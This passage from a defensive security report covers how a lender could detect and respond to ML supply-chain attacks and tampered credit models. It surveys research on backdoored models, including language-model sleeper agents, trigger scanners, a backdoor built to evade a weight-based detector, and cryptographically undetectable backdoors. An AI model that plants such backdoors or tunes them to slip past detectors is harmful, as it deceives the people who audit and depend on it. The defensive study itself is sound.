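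Logins from new places are useful evidence when an attacker works from another country. However, attackers can rent a machine in the lender's region, and a hosted notebook may get a new network address each time it starts.

### Decoy credentials

A *decoy credential* is a key that looks real but gives access to nothing of value. Nobody at the lender has a reason to use it, so an attempt to log in with it strongly suggests that someone has copied it. If each workstation has a different decoy, the attempt also shows which machine it was copied from.

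The alert comes only when someone tries a decoy, and they may have used a real credential by then. If a workstation holds *r* real credentials and *d* decoys, and a thief tries them in random order, the probability that a decoy comes first is *d*/(*r* + *d*). With 20 real credentials and 5 decoys, that is 20%. The order matters less when the thief tests every key automatically, as the March attackers seem to have done with a secret-scanning tool, because the alert then arrives within minutes of the first test. A thief who wants only one kind of key, or who recognises the decoy, may never trigger the alert.

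Public evidence is better for decoy servers than for decoy credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz ran decoy servers that recorded real attacks on LiteLLM, including credential theft. These attackers targeted servers directly rather than through a malicious package. This shows that attackers fall for decoys, but not how often a decoy key on a laptop would catch one. Decoys are cheap enough that the lender should probably use them anyway.

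### Why data science is hard to monitor

New programs and large uploads are weaker signs of compromise on a data scientist's workstation than on a payroll clerk's computer, which runs much the same programs every day. Data scientists routinely install new packages, copy gigabytes of data between systems and leave computations running overnight. Heavy processor use is also a weak sign, because a training job can use as much computing power as a cryptocurrency miner. Microsoft (2026) observed attackers installing such miners through LiteLLM servers.

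Suppose the lender's 200 workstations are each used 250 days a year, for a total of 50,000 workstation-days. If ordinary work triggers a detection rule on 2% of those workstation-days, the lender gets 1,000 false alarms a year from that rule. Requiring two such signals from the same workstation on the same day would reduce this to 50,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 20, if the signals were independent.

The signals are not independent, because installing one new package can contact a new site, start several processes and add unfamiliar files. The real number would therefore be well above 20, but combining signals should still remove most of the false alarms. Trend Micro gives the example of a Python script that suddenly copies Azure passwords, reads a server cluster's access tokens and tries to install a background program. Trend Micro sells a product that looks for such combinations, but it is hard to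 think of an innocent explanation for this one.

### A bulk download and a theft

An alert based only on the volume of data read can't distinguish a data scientist's download from the same download by a thief using that person's password. If a data scientist downloads two million past loan applications to test a new feature, the data store's log records the account and the number of rows read. Both would be the same if the thief ran the query.

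| | Legitimate download | Thief using the password elsewhere | Malicious library on the workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The data scientist's | The data scientist's | The data scientist's |
| Connection comes from | The workstation | An unfamiliar machine | The workstation |
| Records read | What the project needs | Often everything the account can open | Sometimes only what the data scientist loads |
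| Data then goes to | The lender's own systems | The thief's machine | An outside address |
| Data scientist recognises the download | Yes | No | Yes, if the library copied a real one |

Asking the data scientist whether they requested a download takes little effort, and it works well when a thief uses the stolen password from another machine. It fails when a library copies a table that the data scientist has just loaded, because the only download is one they did request. The evidence of that theft is in what left the workstation afterwards, so the lender needs to record outgoing connections as well as data store queries, and to be able to match the two by time.

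### How people noticed the 2026 attacks

In March, a bug in the attackers' code exposed them. The startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 launched another Python process, which ran the startup file again, and so on until the machine crashed. An advisory on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with reporting the problem. Trend Micro says that with better code the attackers might still be stealing credentials unnoticed. Version 1.82.7 had no startup file, so discovery might well have taken longer if the attackers had stopped at that version.

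Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first malicious release. If so, PyPI cannot have removed the releases after 40 or 46 minutes, as some accounts say, because nobody had reported them yet. Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38, nearly three hours after the first release, which is closer to PyPI's own figure of two and a half hours.

On 22 April, a user noticed unusual activity on a server while installing version 2.6.2 of xinference and reported it. The head of the company behind the library confirmed the attack, and the maintainers withdrew three versions. Version 2.6.2 was the last of the three, so apparently nobody had reported the first two. In May, researchers at Aikido Security discovered the campaign that included the malicious mistralai release.

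In October, researchers at the security company Upwind were the first to report the malicious LiteLLM release. According to Jensen and Wang, the LiteLLM team learned of it about 80 minutes after publication.

By then the attacker had been inside LiteLLM's accounts for eleven days. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used two engineers' tokens for the release so that the audit logs would look normal. But the secret-stealing workflows that Zanki later found had left traces in LiteLLM's repository, and the company could have caught the attacker before the release if someone had reviewed those traces.

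None of these detections was publicly credited to a victim's behavioural monitoring. Such monitoring may still work, since a company that blocks malware on one laptop may never announce it. The known cases are also a biased sample. An attack that crashes machines will be noticed sooner than one that quietly copies a password, and some quiet attacks may still be undiscovered.

### Time to detection and time to misuse

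The October attack has the clearest timeline.

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| About 80 minutes | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| About 103 minutes | PyPI freezes it |
| About 160 minutes | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |
| Within about 270 minutes | The attacker tests stolen Amazon credentials |

The last row comes from Wiz, as reported by Martin, and the other rows come from Jensen and Wang. The attacker was checking which of Amazon's AI models each stolen account could use, presumably to run them at the victims' expense. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

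PyPI froze the release 167 minutes before the first tests of the stolen credentials, by Wiz's estimate. The freeze prevented new installations but did nothing about credentials that the malware had already copied. A lender with an infected workstation had those 167 minutes to hear the news, find the machine and revoke its credentials.

Suppose two workstations had installed the release, each held 20 credentials, and revoking each credential took five minutes. One person would need 200 minutes, which is too long. Two people would need 100 minutes and would have to start within 67 minutes of the freeze. In California, where the freeze came at 6:23 in the morning, most staff would still have been at home. The lender should therefore keep a list of what each workstation can reach and have a script ready to revoke all of that access. Even that may not be quick enough, because Wiz saw the testing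 at 270 minutes, but the attacker may have tried other victims' keys earlier.

Late revocation is still worthwhile, since some keys stolen in March still worked in August.

### Rules for machine learning platforms

Hawkins and Thompson found a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of machine learning platforms. A security team could download rules for many common attacks, but had to write its own to detect someone using a stolen login to copy a training dataset or model. Their white paper supplied some rules for detecting this and dataset tampering. They also released a tool that simulates such attacks so that a team can test its alerts.

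It is unclear how far the gap has closed, because there appears to be no newer survey of detection rules for the platforms. Public guidance from 2026 mostly concerns the machines around them. For example, Security Arsenal's rule flags reads of credential files, and Microsoft advises organisations to monitor LiteLLM servers for unexpected programs and access to secrets. Neither measure would detect an attacker who logs in to the lender's registry with a valid password and downloads the default model.

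The lender can test its detection by having an employee copy a harmless dataset from an unfamiliar machine and seeing whether anyone notices. Nobody will notice the copying if the platform doesn't log who reads data. Hawkins and Thompson advise users of Google's Vertex AI to enable these logs and set up alerts based on them.

### Why uninstalling the package is not enough

Starting pip, even to uninstall a malicious package, can run the package's malicious startup file again. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, passes on LiteLLM's warning not to begin with pip, and suggests searching the disk for the malicious files instead. In March, both LiteLLM and FutureSearch had told users to check their version with pip, which would have rerun the malware on any machine with version 1.82.8.

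Uninstalling the package also leaves behind anything the malware put outside it. FutureSearch found that the March malware tried to install a backdoor in the user's settings folder. The October malware's background program could keep running after its files were deleted. The installer could also reinstall the malware from a cached copy of the package. Deleting all these files would not stop an attacker from using a stolen password.

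A better response has five steps:

1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnect it from the network but leave it switched on, because some evidence may exist only in memory. The October malware repeated its theft every hour, so a connected machine would leak each new password its user received. The mistralai malware is another reason to act fast. LiteLLM reports that on machines in certain regions, it had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file.
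2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the memory, disk and logs before cleaning anything. Restarting a container or emptying a temporary folder can destroy the traces that show what ran.
3. **Revoke every credential the machine could reach.** Do this from a different machine, and include login sessions in the browser, since the October malware took cookies as well as passwords. SOC Prime, which sells detection rules, would start with cloud credentials and keys for language models. The lender should give its data store password and repository token the same priority.
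4. **Rebuild the machine from a clean copy.** Issue new credentials only after this, and install a version of the package from before the attack.
5. **Check what the credentials were used for.** Search the logs of the cloud account, data store, repository and registry from the time of installation until the last credential stopped working.

One person should start revoking credentials while another is still copying the disk, because the thief can use them during the investigation. Revoking the data store password may stop other people's jobs if they share it, which is a good reason to give each person a separate password.

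The lender also has to look for other affected machines. Comet, which makes tools for machine learning teams, audited the automated builds of all its repositories in March, according to its *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. It considered build systems the highest risk because they often hold the most powerful credentials. The lender would have to search its laptops and hosted notebooks too.

LiteLLM responded in October by removing every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of. It also set out to revoke every token for every internal system, although it thought it had identified all the tokens the attacker could have reached. This must have been very disruptive, but the company had been attacked through a key that it had meant to revoke and hadn't.

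A workstation may have been compromised even if a search finds no traces. Suppose a workstation has a 50% chance of having run the malicious release, and a search finds traces on 80% of the machines that did. After a clean search, the probability that it ran the release is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%. For a workstation with access to customer records, that is high enough to justify revoking its credentials and rebuilding it. If those credentials also allowed changes to code, data or models, the lender has to check those too, because revoking credentials does not undo changes already made with them.

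## Detecting altered data, inputs and models

To find changes an attacker has already made, the lender has to compare its data, code and models with something it still trusts. It can use four checks to do this.

| Check | Trusted starting point | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare stored files with recorded hashes | Hashes from before the attack, kept where the attacker could not change them | Edits to feature code, training data or model files | Changes in memory, and changes older than the hashes |
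| Recompute features | Raw records, a good copy of the feature code and a clean machine | Features that do not follow from the records | False raw records |
| Run fixed reference cases | Inputs whose correct scores the lender already knows | A change anywhere between the application and the score | A change that affects none of the cases |
| Retrain the model | Good code, data and libraries, and a clean machine | An altered training job or model file | False training data |

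### Checking the halved debt ratio

Take the applicant whose debt-to-income ratio the altered feature code halves from 0.55 to 0.275, which lowers the predicted risk from 73% to 48%.

If the attacker edited the feature code on the serving system, the file's hash won't match the approved one. If the attacker got the edit approved through the repository, the hash will match, because the lender recorded the hash of the bad version. The hash will also match if a malicious package replaced the division function in memory and left the feature code alone. Gao and colleagues warn that a program can't reliably check itself for this kind of change. The package shares the program's memory, so it can overwrite both the checking function and the hashes the function uses. The lender should therefore compare files from a separate machine that reads them without loading the packages.

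Because the customer data store changes every day, the lender could close each day's training records as a batch and hash each batch separately. A mismatch would then point to one day's records rather than to the whole dataset.

A clean machine recomputes the feature by dividing $2,750 by $5,000, then compares the result, 0.55, with the 0.275 that the serving system logged. One application is enough to reveal a change that affects every applicant. But if the clean machine installs the same malicious package, it will also get 0.275, so for a calculation this simple, the lender should write a separate version that uses no outside libraries. The lender also needs the raw records as they stood on the day of the decision, since credit reports change. The check won't detect the change if the malicious code logs 0.55 but passes 0.275 to the model.

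A reference case would catch that manipulation. The lender submits this applicant's details as a test and gets a risk of 48% instead of the expected 73%, whichever component caused the error. The test should compare the predicted risk, not just the decision. An applicant with a ratio of 0.20 and no late payments gets a loan either way, but halving the ratio changes the risk from 20% to 14%.

Reference cases can stop detecting faulty feature code after the next training job. A model trained on halved ratios compensates by learning a coefficient of about 8 instead of 4, so the test passes although the feature code is still wrong. Recomputing the feature or retraining with the correct code would still reveal the error.

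Ordinary retraining also changes the correct scores slightly, so the lender has to update its expected answers each time. It should calculate them on a clean machine, because if it copies them from the deployed system, it may record the attacker's changes as correct.

### Drift and tampering

A model's results can also change without an attack because of drift, which is a change in the population the model serves or in how that population behaves. FinRegLab warns that performance may deteriorate rapidly when people lose jobs, the economy shifts, or consumers change their habits for non-financial reasons. It also notes that credit scores mainly rank applicants, while the actual chance of default at a given score changes with the economy. A rise in defaults is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

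Drift changes who applies and how often they repay, but it doesn't change the score an unaltered system gives a fixed case. If average scores rise while the reference cases score the same and the recomputed features match, the cause is probably a change in the applicants. An attacker who alters the raw records can still make tampering look like drift. To rule that out, the lender has to compare a sample of records with an outside source, such as payslips or the credit bureau's copy.

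An alarm on average scores detects crude changes well. Suppose debt ratios average 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 10,000 applications, chance typically moves the average by about 0.15/√10,000 = 0.0015. Halving every ratio lowers the average by 0.18, or 120 times as much.

The same alarm would miss a change that helps only twenty accomplices. If each of them gains 100 points, the average score over 10,000 applications rises by 0.2 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 100, chance alone typically moves that average by 1 point.

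Averages for small groups are more sensitive. If all twenty accomplices name the same employer, and nobody else does, that employer's average is 100 points too high, while chance would typically move it by about 22. However, the lender would see this only by grouping applicants by employer, and the attacker may have chosen a different detail.

### How many reference cases are enough?

If a change affects a fraction *q* of cases, the probability that *n* random tests include at least one affected case is

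```
1 − (1 − q)^n
```

| Share of cases affected | Chance that 1,000 tests reveal it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 300,000 |

A computer can score 300,000 test applications quickly, so rarity alone is not a serious obstacle. The attacker's choice of which cases to affect is a bigger problem. For example, a backdoored model might approve anyone who names an employer the attacker invented. No past application contains that name, so *q* is zero for tests drawn from past applications, and running more of them will not reveal the backdoor.

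The lender can improve its chances of finding the trigger by varying the details of one refused application. Trying each of 5,000 known employers takes 5,000 tests. If the trigger combines an employer with one of 1,000 loan amounts, trying every combination takes five million. These tests would still miss a trigger that uses an invented employer, because that employer would not be on the list.

Researchers have also applied reference cases to language models. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that asks a running model verification questions and compares the answers with a baseline. But half of the study's 40 responses came from prompts that already contained the trigger, which a real defender would not know.

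### "A compromised model would fail validation"

Validation is the testing that a model has to pass before the lender deploys it. It reliably catches tampering only if it runs on a clean machine and exercises the altered behaviour. If the validation machine has the same malicious package as the training machine, the package can replace the function that calculates accuracy. Even on a clean machine, a backdoored model can do well on every test that lacks the trigger, as models with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind backdoors did.

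Most backdoor research uses images or text, but *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes an attack on models that make predictions from tables, like the lender's. The attacker adds the same set of offsets to each record in a small share of the training data and gives those records the label the attacker wants. Every value stays within the range found in the real data, so a simple range check doesn't detect the changes.

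Researchers tested a backdoor attack on Google's AutoML service, which trains models automatically, by poisoning 2% of the training records. On a credit card dataset, accuracy on normal records was 99.95% for a clean model and 99.97% for the backdoored one. The backdoored model gave the attacker's chosen answer on 100% of records with the trigger. On a census dataset used to predict income, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 87.2% and the attack worked 98% of the time. The service gave no warning for any of the five datasets tested.

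Searching the training data for unusual records didn't help. The census dataset had 520 poisoned records and 25,528 clean ones. One standard method, Isolation Forest, flagged 520 records, all of them clean. Another, DBSCAN, did worse than random selection, flagging 94 of the poisoned records (18%) and 14,204 of the clean ones (56%).

The attack would be harder to use against the lender than these figures suggest. The trigger can shift any of an applicant's details, including credit bureau data that the applicant can't choose. An attacker who controls the feature code could add the trigger, but could also just halve the debt ratio instead. The result is still strong evidence that good accuracy on a table of normal records doesn't rule out a backdoor.

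Validation catches careless attacks, and it would catch the halved ratio if the validators knew the correct scores. It is also the right stage to run the other checks, provided the lender deploys a model with the same hash as the one it tested.

### Searching a model for a backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to find it by examining the model. This is easy for the lender's two-feature formula, which has only three numbers to read. Large neural networks have millions or billions of parameters, so researchers have developed special tools for examining them.

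The largest test of such tools was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters and is fast, but works much less well on large models. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful.

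Reese and colleagues measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 17 rounds of tests, the listed trigger-inversion results ranged from 0.61 to 1.00. Two teams scored 1.00 on language models in April 2024, yet the report's summary describes the security of large language models as unsolved. The perfect scores don't contradict this, because the competition used a limited set of backdoors and an attacker can invent new ones. The researchers also found that detectors often fail when moved from one kind of data to another. Ordinary models, they found, can learn exploitable shortcuts without any attacker, so an alarm doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model.

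Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft for language models. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these may repeat the poisoned training examples.
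2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It tries these pieces as triggers and measures whether they change the model's internal activity and answers in ways typical of a backdoor.
4. It reports a backdoor if one of the best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token (a word or part of a word) from the five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

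Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the parameters of the trusted model from those of the suspect model that was fine-tuned from it, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It compares the results with those from a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same trusted model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

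A third tool, UNMASK, looks for triggers in the inputs to a running model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested it on a type of language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

| Test | Models | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output, and 5 of 6 that made the model write insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
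| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | Two language models with about 360 million parameters each | A trigger token in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, after a correction (2 of 6 before) |
| Khilar, attackers who knew the method | Small language models | 0 of 16 and 0 of 8, for two kinds of attack | |
| *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* | One model with 8 billion parameters, given four different backdoors | Separated triggered from clean inputs with at least 88% accuracy | Threshold set to flag about 5% of clean inputs |

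The samples of clean models are small. Even if Microsoft's scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have a 0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5% chance of raising no false alarms in a sample of 13.

Results also depend on who runs the test. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT, a detector from one of the TrojAI teams. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT on their own backdoored models, it detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the models in three families and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. They were comparing it with their own scanner, which scored higher in all four. In turn, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions whether backdoored models reliably leak their triggers. Of 512 random outputs from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor, only one was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This test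 was simpler than Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that the scanner would have trouble detecting triggers defined by a topic or tone instead of a fixed phrase.

Even knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful behaviour to the topic or situation that sets it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

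In Khilar's second set of results, perhaps the most important for a defender, one attacker added the detector's own measurement to the training objective as a term to minimise. The detector then failed every time, while the backdoor worked perfectly and accuracy on normal inputs did not change. A clean scan is therefore some evidence against a standard backdoor but little evidence against one built by an attacker who knows what the scanner measures.

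### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

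The paper contains two kinds of result, and they make different promises.

The first applies to any model, but only when the defender can submit inputs and see outputs without looking inside. The attacker adds a hidden check for whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature. If they do, the model gives the attacker's answer. Without the signing key, finding even one input on which the original and altered models differ would take an unrealistic amount of computing time. This assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, an assumption most internet security also depends on. The guarantee doesn't cover a defender who reads the model's code, where a signature check might look very odd.

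Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor even from a defender who has the training data and every parameter, but only in particular simple designs. These are models built on random Fourier features, which transform inputs with random numbers, and a type of neural network with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but supplies carefully chosen numbers in place of random ones. To tell these from truly random numbers, the defender would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

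Neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning the data would probably leave traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule for recognising triggers if that rule entered the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If a training procedure can teach a model the rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn can't enter the model this way.

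Kaneko's result offers the lender limited reassurance. The defender needs inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and usually has none until after an attack. The proof also excludes attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write to the parameters directly. A malicious library on the training machine could do both, so Kaneko's guarantee only partly covers the attacks in this report.

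A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to inputs can do this if the defender knows how large the attacker's alterations are. Rounding every requested loan to the nearest $100 would also destroy a signal in the last two digits. An attacker who expected this could use larger alterations, though these would be easier to notice. Further training is less reliable, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

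### Retraining and training records

The lender can replace the suspect model instead of trying to detect a backdoor in it. Retraining from scratch on a clean machine, with trusted code and data and random numbers the lender generated itself, removes any backdoor that came from the old code, parameters or randomness, even an undetectable one. But if the training data is poisoned, retraining on it would put the same backdoor into the new model.

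Retraining is harder to use as proof that the old model was altered, because two training jobs can produce slightly different models even if nobody tampered with either. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition matters. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split a long sum into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Each rounding difference slightly changes the next adjustment to the parameters, and the differences between the two models can grow over millions of adjustments. Random starting values and the order of the training examples also make the models differ, unless the lender fixes them. Libraries such as PyTorch have settings that force a fixed order of operations, but these can slow training and don't guarantee the same result on a different processor or library version.

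Two models may therefore have different hashes even if nobody has tampered with either. This hardly matters for the lender's formula, because rounding might change a coefficient in the tenth decimal place but won't turn 4 into 8. For a large network, the lender would have to compare the two models' predictions and allow small differences. That comparison has the same weakness as reference cases, since the predictions may match on every input except those containing the trigger.

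A training record, or provenance, makes both uses of retraining more practical. For each model, it should list the random starting values, the type of processor, and the hashes of the dataset, training code, feature code, packages and finished model. The training service should write and sign this record, because a malicious training script could write a false one. As with a signed package release, a genuine record doesn't show that the code or data were good.

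The record is most useful once the lender has found something wrong. If the halved ratio entered the feature code on 3 June, the lender can identify and withdraw every model trained with that version, then retrain from the last good version. Without the record, the lender would have to suspect every model trained since the workstation was first compromised, and it may not know when that was.
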